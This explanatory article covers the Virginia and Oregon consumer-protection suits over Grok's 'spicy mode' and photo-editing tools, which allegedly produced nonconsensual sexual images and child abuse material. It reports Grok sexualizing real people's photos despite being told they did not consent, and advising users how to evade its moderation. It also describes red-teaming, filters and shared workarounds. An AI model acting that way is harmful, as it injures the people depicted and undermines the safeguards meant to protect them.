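# Grok's spicy mode as described in the Virginia and Oregon complaints

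## What is Grok's spicy mode, and who is suing over it?

Spicy mode is a setting that permits sexual content in Grok Imagine, the part of Grok that generates and edits images and video. Grok is an AI chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's group of companies, available inside X (formerly Twitter) and through a separate app and website. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's rocket company SpaceX and its subsidiaries over sexual images that people had made with Grok. They allege that spicy mode let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a sexual or nude image or video, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), a Reuters report on the filings. The states have not yet proved these allegations in court.

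People often use the phrase "spicy mode" more loosely, including for images that may have been made without it. Fortune (2026) wrote that the mode had allowed users to create explicit content and that a backlash from governments worldwide followed, which makes the setting sound like the cause of all the problems in January 2026. Many of the images at issue came from people on X who told Grok to alter photographs that somebody else had posted there. The California broadcaster KQED, citing court filings in a South Carolina woman's suit against the developer, reported that she posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January and discovered the next day that Grok had used it to generate an image of her and had posted the result publicly. An image like hers may have come from the ordinary editing tool, without the spicy setting. The states' accusations cover both the setting and the editing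 tool.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of minors, including AI-generated imagery where the law or the source counts it. US law requires internet companies to report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, as Michigan Public (2026) explained in its coverage of a private suit over Grok. Researchers who count Grok's output mostly use a broader category, "sexualized images", which can include people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudity.

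### The companies behind Grok

Grok's developer began 2026 as xAI. It also owned X at the time, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's January press release, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February, and in July the business became SpaceXAI. On 4 October, Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* that Musk had announced it would become SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence".

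The states are suing SpaceX and two of its subsidiaries: SpaceX Super Intelligence, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which owns and operates X (together, the companies). The developer is more than one legal entity. An earlier complaint by the City of Baltimore (2026) listed x.AI Corp. and x.AI LLC as separate defendants and referred to them together as "x.AI".

Press accounts differ on who the defendants are. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), an Associated Press report, listed SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence, as did The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. as the only defendant. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*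 (Blair and Lewis, 2026) used the developer's old name, xAI. The longer list is safer because two outlets give it and it fits the corporate structure. Oregon's press release, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), used "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together, so an Oregon statement about "xAI" may be about X.

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in the press release that "SpaceX allowed Grok and the X platform" to create and share the material. SpaceX did not yet own xAI, Grok's developer, when the image-editing tool opened to everyone in December 2025 or when the backlash came a month later. Rayfield was using the present owner's name for decisions xAI made in those first two months. His description fits better from February onward.

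### From launch to lawsuit

The main dates are these:

- 2023: Musk launched Grok and began distributing it through X, as Insurance Journal (2026) recounted.
- 15 August 2025: A coalition of fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). The tool then belonged to a standalone app, which put some friction in the way of using real photographs. An xAI employee had said that it could "do nudity".
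- December 2025: Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users, by Virginia's account.
- Early January 2026: A global backlash began once it became clear that people could make realistic but fake sexualized images of others, some of which, researchers warned, appeared to depict children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and California opened an investigation. xAI stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images.
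- Mid-January 2026: xAI said that it had restricted image editing and had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal".
- 23 January 2026: Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI.
- 24 March 2026: Baltimore sued under its own consumer protection ordinance, arguing that xAI had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.
- October 2026: The company told investors in a securities filing that Virginia was weighing legal action.
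- 23 November 2026: Virginia and Oregon sued.

The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that easy access to strangers' pictures mattered at least as much as the permissive setting. If the xAI employee was right, Grok Imagine could already produce nudity in August 2025, and consumer groups were already alarmed by it. But the surge of images came only after December, when the editing tool became available to everyone on a network full of other people's photographs. The attorneys general who wrote in January complained about both the setting and the access to pictures.

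### The January letter

Virginia and Oregon had set out their objections to xAI ten months before they sued, in a 23 January letter from a bipartisan group. The DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* lists all the signatories, who came from 31 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania led the group. California did not sign, though it was one of the few states with a formal investigation under way.

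Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a law firm's summary of the letter, says the attorneys general believed xAI had designed some of Grok's behavior as "a feature, not a bug", partly because it had developed text and image models to include explicit content such as spicy mode. They conceded that other AI platforms have similar problems and that outside "bad actors" help create the images. But they argued that Grok deserved special attention because it made such images easy to produce and was the only one of these platforms connected to a social network with a huge user base.

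They asked xAI to explain how it would do four things:

- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate imagery and CSAM, and not merely put the capability behind a paywall;
- remove the images that already existed;
- suspend the users who had made illegal content and report them to the authorities;
- let every X user decide whether Grok may edit what they post.

The third and fourth demands would apply even if spicy mode did not exist, because they concern X as a place where people publish photographs. They would have little purpose for an image generator without a social network.

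The letter was less hostile than the later lawsuits. The attorneys general thanked xAI for meeting with some of them, and the DC office accepted that the company's recent measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images. They wanted an assurance that the measures would last. They also noted that the federal Take It Down Act, which became enforceable in May 2026, would soon require platforms to honor removal requests. Kelley Drye's lawyers read the letter as stopping short of accusing xAI of designing the platform for malicious purposes.

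By November the states had dropped that restraint. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote in his complaint that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", and Rayfield said that they had promoted the lack of safety measures as "spicy mode". The wording is close to that of the January letter, but the claim is stronger because it concerns what the companies intended. The letter cannot prove intent, since its signatories relied partly on published reports. It is, however, good evidence that the developer knew from late January 2026 that both states objected to spicy mode, and why.

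### The two cases

Jones filed in a state court in Richmond under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act. Rayfield filed in an Oregon state court under that state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. The legal journalist Chris Geidner identified both statutes the same day. The suits are separate, but the two offices worked together, announcing them jointly and hiring the same law firm, that of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Jones and Rayfield are both Democrats, and none of the Republicans who had signed the January letter joined them in suing.

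Both states are suing under consumer protection law, not prosecuting anyone for making or possessing an image. They argue that the companies misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted spicy mode without adequate safeguards, and they want damages, penalties and court orders that would make the companies stop. On this theory, the companies wronged ordinary account holders as well as the people depicted in the images. Jones said the company had falsely reassured the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts about the safety of their data and images.

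The companies blame users. In a statement, SpaceX Super Intelligence called sexual content involving minors abhorrent, whether real or AI-generated, and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image and video tool.

Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue, though several others had announced investigations. More than a dozen individuals have also sued SpaceX, saying that Grok generated nonconsensual sexual images of them as adults or as minors. In Britain, the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of herself, and the company has answered that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach a person's right to privacy. That defense would be of limited use against Virginia and Oregon, because their claims depend on what the companies told consumers. SpaceX has itself sued at least two people in the United States,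 accusing them of using Grok to create CSAM.

### How far to trust a complaint

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it, the plaintiff alleges what the defendant did and which laws the defendant broke, with proof to come later. The standard for including an allegation is fairly low. The City of Baltimore, for instance, pleaded partly on "information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff has reason to think are true but does not know first-hand.

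Both states draw heavily on news outlets' investigations of the tool's rollout, the backlash and the company's response, Rankin reported. This helps the states in one respect, because the journalists did their work before the lawsuits and had no case to win. But when a state repeats a newspaper's finding about spicy mode, it adds no new evidence, and the claim is still only as reliable as the newspaper's sources. A judge will generally want to hear from the witness or see the document behind the article.

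Investigators from Jones's office examined Grok's image moderation themselves and found it inconsistent, Claims Journal reported. This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from one side of the case. Virginia also quotes Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The companies published the prompt, so there should be little dispute about its wording, though there may be about its effect on Grok's behavior. For the number of images, Virginia relies on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse. The estimate's reliability depends on the group's sample and on what it counted as sexualized.

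The best evidence about spicy mode is probably in the companies' records of who used the setting and for what, and in their internal messages about why they built it that way. If the courts don't dismiss the cases early, the states can demand these files in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material.

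## How do the states say one photo became a nude or sexual image or video?

Virginia and Oregon allege that a person with one ordinary photograph of somebody could use Grok to make a sexual image or video of them. The Record, in its account of the suits, wrote that users discovered how easy this was in December 2025 and that the people in the photographs often didn't know about it. The states describe several ways of making these images and videos, including spicy mode, though press reports disagree about what that mode did.

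### Why one picture is enough

An image model is a program that developers train on a huge number of pictures, usually with captions. In one common design, called diffusion, they add random noise to the training pictures and train the model to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise, step by step, into a new picture that fits a written description. Another design divides a picture into small pieces and predicts them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. xAI said that Aurora, the image model it released for Grok in December 2024, uses the second design. The states' allegations don't depend on which design Grok uses.

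When a user asks for an edit, the software converts the uploaded photo into numbers and feeds them to the model along with the instruction. The model generates a whole new picture from both. Anything the user didn't ask to change, such as the face, hair, pose or lighting, tends to come out close to the original. The model fills in the rest with whatever is likely, given its training.

When an edit removes clothing from a photo, the model generates a plausible body from patterns in pictures of other people and matches it to the pose and skin tone in the photo. The nudity is fabricated, because the photo contains no information about what was under the clothing. But the face is still recognizable, and a stranger may be unable to tell that the picture is fake.

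Around 2018, putting a particular person's face into a video typically required training a model on hundreds of pictures of that person, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Current image models are already trained on people in general, so they need only one photo, such as a school portrait, to show which person to depict. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Tennessee suit by three teenagers in which the abusers had used yearbook and homecoming photos of one of the plaintiffs. Stanciuc reported that plaintiffs in a class action say people used Grok's tools on their childhood photos.

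Animating a still works in a similar way. The model uses the picture as the opening frame and generates the frames that follow, drawing on what it learned from video about how people and objects move. A six-second clip at 24 frames per second has 144 frames, so the model generates the other 143. Because the original picture fixes only how the clip begins, the clip can open on a fully dressed person and turn sexual a second or two later, without anyone first making a nude still.

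### The routes through Grok

Oregon alleges that users could ask Grok to alter images that other people had posted on X, including by tagging the @grok account in a reply (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Virginia says X put Grok's editing tools inside the social network in late 2025 (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). People could also use Grok's own app or website, and Grok Imagine had a Spicy setting.

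| Route | Who could use it | From when | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy setting in Grok Imagine | Paying subscribers at launch, more people later | August 2025 | In the user's own app, until the user shared it |
| Editing control on pictures posted to X | All X users at first; X put some image features behind a paywall in January 2026 | Late December 2025 | On the user's screen, ready to post on X |
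| Reply tagging @grok | X users, with the same January limits | The surge began in late December 2025 | In a reply on X, usually public |
| Standalone app and website | Grok users, whether or not they had found the picture on X | August 2025 for Grok Imagine in the app | On the user's own device, until the user shared it |

The first and last rows overlap because Spicy is a setting that people could choose in the app. People could also use the app to edit a photo without choosing Spicy, which is one reason it is hard to tell from a finished image alone whether spicy mode was involved.

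Grok Imagine came out in August 2025, but Silverman's report also refers to its launch "on X", which happened months later. Harrison Dupré dates the feature for altering images and video to late December, which fits Virginia's "late 2025" and The Record's account of what users discovered that month.

Tagging @grok was the most public route. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, warned in a risk assessment that everybody on X may be able to see an exchange with the account, so harmful content can reach a very large audience at once. Oregon also points to scale, citing a figure from SpaceX filings of about 550 million monthly active users for X and Grok combined. Tagging @grok in a reply often created and published the image in one step, whereas someone who made an image in the app had to decide to publish it.

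Common Sense Media also found that the @grok account had weaker content rules than the Grok app. But its examples include stereotypes and abuse, which are mostly matters of text. It would take a separate test to show that the account, the most public way to make images with Grok, was also more permissive about nudity.

### Following one photograph

Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself in a winter coat on X in the last days of December 2025, and a man she has never met wants to make a sexual image of her.

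He could use the editing control on the picture itself, without saving the photograph or opening another app. Grok would return an altered version, which he could post on X or keep. The woman would learn of it only if he posted it and she or someone who knew her came across it.

He could instead reply to her post and tag @grok. Grok's account would then post the altered picture in the replies beneath her photo, where her friends and colleagues might see it before she did. The South Carolina plaintiff whose case KQED reported describes something similar. She reported the altered image to X to try to get it taken down.

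In a third version, he saves the photograph and uploads it to Grok's app or website. The result appears only on his device, so she receives no notification and X has no post to remove. He may send the image to people she knows through another service, and she may never find out which program he used to make it. Because he starts from a saved file, he can do the same with pictures that were never on X, such as the yearbook photos in the Tennessee case.

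The Spicy setting comes in later, as one of the styles a Grok Imagine user can choose when turning a still picture into a short video. If the man chose it, he would get a sexual clip. The other three versions of the story don't need that step. If the ordinary editing tool allowed the request, it could produce a nude image of the woman in the winter coat without anyone selecting Spicy.

Each version starts with the same harmless photograph of a woman and ends with a fabricated sexual image of her. The versions differ in how much effort the man needed and how soon other people saw the result. The two routes inside X took the least effort, and only the tagged reply automatically showed the image to the woman's own followers.

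### Did spicy mode start from a photograph or from an AI-generated image?

Stanciuc and Claims Journal both report that the states describe spicy mode as a way to turn an existing photo into a sexual image or video. Silverman, writing only about Oregon's complaint, reported that the mode let users turn AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. In Silverman's description, the starting image is one Grok has already made rather than a real photograph, and the result is always a video.

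The two descriptions are compatible if they cover different parts of the same process. A photo that Grok has edited is itself an AI-generated image, so someone who edits a photo and then animates the result has turned both an existing photo and an AI-generated image into a sexual video. Stanciuc and Claims Journal describe the original photo and the final video. Silverman describes the last step, animation, which is the only one where the user selects Spicy.

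Silverman's version probably describes the setting itself more exactly, at least as it stood at launch. The consumer groups that complained about Grok Imagine in August 2025 noted some obstacles to using real photographs, which suggests that the Spicy setting was then meant mainly for stills that Grok had generated. The broader version better summarizes what the states say people could do with Grok as a whole by January 2026, when every picture on X had editing tools.

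### One setting, or the whole design?

The reported wording of both complaints suggests that spicy mode is a single feature. In the passage of Virginia's complaint that The Record quotes, Jones accuses the companies of having "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and of marketing a "'spicy mode' built to produce nudity". Because he makes these accusations separately, "spicy mode" doesn't seem to be his name for the missing safeguards. In Oregon's complaint, as Silverman describes it, "Spicy" is a mode of Grok Imagine and one part of a broader effort to set Grok apart from its competitors.

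The looser sense comes from the publicity around the suits. In Duncan's press release, Rayfield said the companies had promoted the lack of safety measures as "spicy mode", which stretches the phrase to cover everything Grok failed to block. His remark is less precise than his own complaint appears to be. Headlines can also be imprecise. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes to "lawsuits", in the plural, a phrase that The Record quotes from Virginia's.

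In January, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* described xAI as having developed Grok's image generation models to include a spicy mode that generates explicit content. This use of the term differs from the others because it treats the mode as part of the models, not only as a menu option.

California's version has some technical merit, because a menu option can't add an ability that the underlying model lacks. If xAI trained its models so that they could generate convincing nudity, every route that used those models had that ability, and only filters could keep an ordinary edit from producing a nude image. Selecting Spicy would then at most push the output toward sexual content and relax some of the filters. A model trained without sexual images would have produced much less nudity by any route, though people could still have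 used it to make pictures of someone in underwear or swimwear.

OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) summarizes the states' argument as a claim that Musk's companies disregarded safety in how they built Grok and how they rolled it out. That argument would survive a finding that few of the January images came from the Spicy setting, though such a finding might defeat an argument about the setting alone. Both complaints seem to use "spicy mode" for one feature of Grok Imagine and treat that feature as evidence about the design of the whole product.

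### What reporters found at launch

Journalists tried Grok Imagine as soon as it came out, and its sexual uses were publicly reported from the start. In its August request for an investigation, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited articles from TechCrunch, Mashable and PCMag published in the first days of that month. TechCrunch reported in its headline that the tool let people make "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content, the usual label for sexual material online.

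The tests had mixed results. Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch found that many of her more explicit requests produced only blurred videos with a notice that Grok had moderated them, though she got some partly nude images. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge asked Grok for an innocuous picture of a famous singer, picked one of the stills it generated, and chose Spicy for the video. She got a topless clip without asking for nudity. The image generator did not produce nude stills when she asked for them directly.

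The filters at launch blocked some things, and seem to have been stricter about what users typed than about what the Spicy setting added. That is awkward for xAI, because a filter that looks for sexual requests doesn't help much when the product's own preset adds the sexual content. However, two reporters made only a few attempts in the tool's first days. Image models give different results each time, and xAI could change the filters at any time. The tests show that the setting could produce nudity of a real person in August 2025, but not how often it did so or how it behaved in December.

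Weatherbed's test is also relevant to the disagreement about photographs. She uploaded nothing and animated an AI-generated picture, which matches Silverman's description of the setting, but the picture depicted a real person. A model can depict a celebrity from the name alone because its training data includes so many pictures of them. Private people are safer in this respect because Grok would generally need a photograph to depict them. That protection mattered less once the editing control appeared on everybody's pictures in December.

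### Musk's rule about imaginary adults

On 14 January 2026, at the height of the backlash, Musk posted that with the adult (NSFW) setting enabled, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Popular AI reproduces the post, in which Musk also compared the standard to what viewers can see in R-rated films on Apple TV. He called this the de facto standard in America and said it would vary elsewhere with local law.

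Musk wrote of "NSFW" rather than spicy mode, but PCMag's launch report had used the two terms together for the same feature, and his post is the clearest public statement of what the company's owner thought Grok should permit. In it, Musk concedes part of what Virginia alleges. The adult setting was intended to produce nudity, so the phrase "built to produce nudity" is fair to that extent. But Musk denied that the setting was meant to produce nudity of real people, and the states say Grok harmed real people.

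The post states a rule for what Grok is "supposed" to do. It does not prove that Grok followed the rule or that the rule was in force before 14 January. Weatherbed's August clip broke the rule because it showed a real singer rather than an imaginary person. Either xAI had not yet adopted the rule when it launched the setting, or it had and the product did not comply. The states could use either explanation, though the second fits better with the company's position that it forbade such images and had to strengthen its protections.

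The rule is also hard to apply by looking at a picture, because nothing in the pixels reliably distinguishes a photograph of a real woman from a realistic image of a woman who does not exist. The picture's source is a better guide. If a user describes an adult in general terms and Grok generates the image from scratch, the person is probably imaginary. If the user starts from an upload or from somebody's post on X, there is good reason for the software to treat the person as real.

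On that basis, Musk's rule would have allowed almost no nudity on two of the four routes, the editing control and the tagged reply. Both started from pictures that people had posted. Some of those were artworks or AI images, but a great many were photographs of the users themselves. Silverman reported that X announced its restrictions on editing images of real people on the day of Musk's post. By then the editing tools had been open to X users for about three weeks.

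## Which safeguards do the states say were missing, and what does the company answer?

Oregon alleges that the companies knew people could use image generators to make CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery, and that they released Grok without adequate protections anyway. According to Silverman, the state lists four protections as industry standard: adversarial testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how people get past the limits.

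In Silverman's summary, Oregon alleges that Grok lacked "adequate" testing and "effective" monitoring. Oregon seems to be disputing the quality of Grok's safeguards, not claiming that it had none, so the company can't rebut the allegation just by showing that it ran some tests and had some filters.

### The four protections

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a system produce harmful output before its public release so that the developer can fix the problems they find. For an image editor, the obvious test is to upload photographs of consenting colleagues and ask for sexual versions, which a small team could do in an afternoon. Testing for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is harder. When Grok Imagine came out in 2025, US law gave developers no exemption for making such images as a test, so they had to test related abilities separately, such as whether the model would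 sexualize adults and how it handled people of uncertain age. The company therefore has a partial excuse for limited testing involving children, but this excuse doesn't cover tests involving adults.

Most public evidence about xAI's testing comes from other lawsuits against the company. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* describes a private suit whose plaintiff alleges that xAI "did not use appropriate red teaming" for Grok. Devin Kim, a former employee, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety, particularly in Grok, "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*, Kim led research tooling for Grok and argued that the company was moving too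 fast.

Kim worked inside the company, unlike most of its critics. But he reportedly warned about discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, not sexual images, and he left in September 2025, about three months before the editing tools became available to all X users. If a court believes him, his account would support the claim that xAI gave safety a low priority, but it would provide little evidence about how xAI tested spicy mode.

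A request filter examines the user's words and any uploaded picture before the model generates anything, and an output filter examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Both usually rely on classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely something is to belong to a category such as nudity. The developer chooses the score at which the software blocks an image. A stricter threshold stops more abuse but also blocks more harmless pictures, such as beach photos.

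The output filter matters more for spicy mode because the setting could add nudity that the user didn't ask for in the prompt. When someone edits a photograph, an output filter can also compare the upload with the result. If the person is dressed in the upload and undressed in the result, the filter can detect that without having to infer what the user intended.

Grok had some filters. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal article from the month Grok Imagine launched, noted that Grok seemed to have some filters on sexual images, and reporters who tried the tool that month found that some of their videos were blurred. The states therefore have a stronger case that the filters were too weak, or did not cover every way of producing sexual content, than that xAI had none.

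Oregon alleges that the companies did not get adequate outside evaluation before release, when they could still have changed the product without anyone being harmed. Outside evaluators have less reason than employees to overlook a fault that would delay a launch. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, an outside evaluation done after release, rates Grok an unacceptable risk for teenagers, citing weak guardrails and poor identification of teenage users.

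The last protection on Oregon's list applies after launch. Users found ways around Grok's limits on sexual images and shared these workarounds openly, and Virginia alleges that the companies failed to fix them promptly, according to Rankin. No developer can foresee every workaround, so the fairer measure is how quickly it fixes those it could easily have found, such as those shared publicly.

### What xAI wrote in the system prompt

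Virginia's most specific evidence about Grok's design is the system prompt that the companies published. Rankin quotes the state's allegation that the prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent", treated words like "teenage" and "girl" as not always referring to a minor, and put few limits on sexual content.

Taken separately, the first two instructions are not strange. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a May 2024 guide to how its models should behave, also recommended assuming the best intentions. An 18-year-old is a teenager, and many people call grown women girls. But Grok can't check anyone's age, and wrongly agreeing to a sexual request may produce CSAM, which is worse than wrongly denying an adult a picture. A cautious developer would instruct the model to refuse whenever the age was in doubt, but xAI's wording encourages it to agree.

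Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that xAI's prompt also barred Grok from helping users who clearly intended to create CSAM. This counts in the company's favor, though perhaps only slightly, because a model that assumes good intent will seldom classify a user's intent as clearly bad.

It is uncertain how much any of this affected the images. A system prompt guides the language model, which reads a user's message and can pass a request on to the image generator. People who tagged @grok were writing to that language model, but those who picked Spicy from a menu in Grok Imagine may not have been, so the prompt probably explains more about the public replies than about the Spicy setting. The companies could test this by running the same requests with and without the disputed lines, if they still have the models they used in December 2025.

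### "Stripped out" or "declined to implement"?

Virginia makes two claims about how Grok came to lack safeguards. In its passage on spicy mode, the state alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards". In another passage, Rankin reports, it alleges that they "declined to implement" safeguards that most major developers use. Both claims can't be true of the same safeguard, but they could both be true if the companies removed some safeguards and never adopted others.

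The best public evidence that safeguards were removed concerns real photographs. The Consumer Federation of America's January 2026 letter recalled that the standalone app had made real photographs harder to use the previous August. The group's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI Tool* (2025) described the "spicy" feature as a way to make nude videos from images that Grok's own generator had created. By late December, X users could edit a real photograph where they found it.

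An obstacle was therefore gone, but that isn't quite the same as stripping out a safeguard. The obstacle may have been a side effect of keeping the tool in a separate app, and the editing control on X was a new feature rather than an existing one with a restriction removed. "Stripped out" would be accurate if xAI's engineers had blocked edits of real people in August and then turned the block off for the launch on X, but the public record does not show that they did.

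The claim that xAI "declined to implement" safeguards has better support. xAI chose the permissive wording of the system prompt, and Musk has confirmed that the adult setting was supposed to produce some nudity. The plaintiff in a private class action also alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, does not use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive content from its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

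A developer that wants its model to draw nude adults can't reasonably remove all nudity from the training images, though it can and should still remove CSAM. If xAI kept the nudity for spicy mode, that choice weakened Grok's protections even when users never selected the mode.

### How other developers handle sexual images

Rankin reports Virginia's argument that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to produce sexualized images. The developers' own policies support a weaker claim. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids nonconsensual intimate imagery and content made for sexual gratification. OpenAI's usage policies forbid nonconsensual intimate content. OpenAI also said in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety document, that it filters graphic sexual material and CSAM out of its image-generation training data.

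In April 2024 Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies signed child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. They promised, among other things, to keep abuse material out of training data and to stress-test their models during development. xAI was not an original signatory. The principles are voluntary and concern children, so they don't help define a standard for fake nudes of adults. But they are decent evidence that the larger developers regarded testing and data filtering as normal by the time Grok Imagine launched.

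Like its rivals, xAI had written rules against sexual exploitation, so the difference is in enforcement. Virginia's wording on enforcement is too strong. The article on *Grok, Garcia* mentions a study showing that people could bypass the filters on OpenAI's DALL-E with enough effort. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had turned photos of clothed women into bikini pictures in response to plain requests.

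A few weeks later, by contrast, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama all refused when Reuters gave them the same or nearly the same requests as Grok. Google and OpenAI may have tightened their filters in between, or the requests may have differed in ways that mattered. The results suggest that the main rivals made such images harder to get than Grok did, but don't show that they made them impossible to get.

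### The measures of 14 January

On 14 January 2026, about two weeks after the surge began, X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. X said this restriction also applied to paying subscribers. A separate measure blocked users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only where the law forbids it. X also said it removed high-priority content, including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity.

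Virginia alleges that X's January statements about these changes were "false, deceptive or misleading", in part because users could still make nonconsensual sexualized images through Grok's standalone app and website, Rankin reported.

Of the three adjectives, "misleading" is the easiest to defend on this ground. X's promise was about the @Grok account, so it could be literally true even if the app would still undress anybody. Most readers probably didn't notice the limitation, because they had spent two weeks reading that Grok was undressing people, and X now said it had stopped an account called Grok from doing so. If Musk assured the public and regulators that Grok could no longer generate such images, as The Record reports, he encouraged the broader interpretation.

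The claim about removing content can be checked against a figure from the Oregon Department of Justice. According to the department, nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later. The center's published estimates imply that it found roughly 100 such images in its sample, so about 30 were still up. That is a small number for estimating a removal rate, but leaving those images up is still a serious failure, given that outside researchers had managed to find them.

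### What testers found afterwards

Several groups tested Grok after the announcement, Reuters most systematically. Nine of its reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualized or humiliating versions. They told it that the person in the picture had not consented. The Guardian and AI Forensics, a research nonprofit based in Paris, ran shorter checks in mid-January. Virginia's investigators also tested Grok, in some cases shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI.

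| Tester | When | Part of Grok tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, first round | 14–16 January 2026 | Chatbot | Sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) |
| Reuters, second round | 27–28 January 2026 | Chatbot | Sexualized images in response to 29 of 43 requests (67%) |
| The Guardian | Mid-January 2026 | Standalone version | Videos of clothed women stripping to bikinis, which a reporter could then post on X |
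| AI Forensics | Mid-January 2026 | Website | Photorealistic nudity still possible |
| Virginia's investigators | Shortly before 23 November 2026 | Image moderation | Inconsistent |

The Reuters results are the most damaging for the company because the reporters needed no tricks. They told Grok that the subject objected, and it still complied most of the time. Grok complied less often in the second round, but with so few requests a drop of that size could easily be chance, and Reuters could not say what caused it. The reporters also counted sexualized images, not only nudes, so the test doesn't show how often Grok would have produced full nudity.

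Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualized images than before. This fits the attorneys general's concession, in their January letter, that the volume of images appeared to have fallen. The evidence suggests that X had largely done what it announced for the @Grok account but had left other ways of using Grok much less protected.

The Guardian's check shows why restricting one account was not enough. The reporter made a video outside X and then posted it there without any sign of moderation. The clip could reach the same audience as a reply from @grok, though posting it took an extra step. X could have screened the upload even if Grok's app had failed to.

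Virginia's own tests are the most relevant to whether the problem continues, because they took place ten months after the others. "Inconsistent" presumably means that Grok refused some requests and granted similar ones. That would be better than the results Reuters got in January, though how much better is hard to know without a count of requests and refusals. Image models' responses vary between attempts, so a user who is refused can ask again. A determined user will get past even a filter that blocks nine attempts in ten fairly soon, unless the company also limits repeated attempts or suspends the account.

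The investigators also found that Grok would advise users on how to get around its moderation, according to Claims Journal. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because chatbots often describe their own workings wrongly. Tech Policy Press cautions that Grok's comments about its treatment of the plaintiff in the private class action are unreliable for the same reason. The state would need to show that someone followed the advice and got a forbidden image.

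### The company's answer

SpaceX Super Intelligence replied on 23 November in a statement that it emailed to Newsweek and that X's Safety account posted. Silverman reproduces most of it. The company said that protecting children was "non-negotiable" and that X and Grok had no place for sexual content involving minors or for explicit images of real people made without their consent. It blamed people who had deliberately violated its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

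The company also said that when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok Imagine earlier in the year, it promptly tightened protections designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It said it keeps testing and adjusting them as abusers change tactics. According to the company, classifiers screen every prompt before generation and every output after it. When someone tries to break the safeguards, the company says it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement, and it wants offenders prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law. Claims Journal noted that the statement did not directly address the lawsuits.

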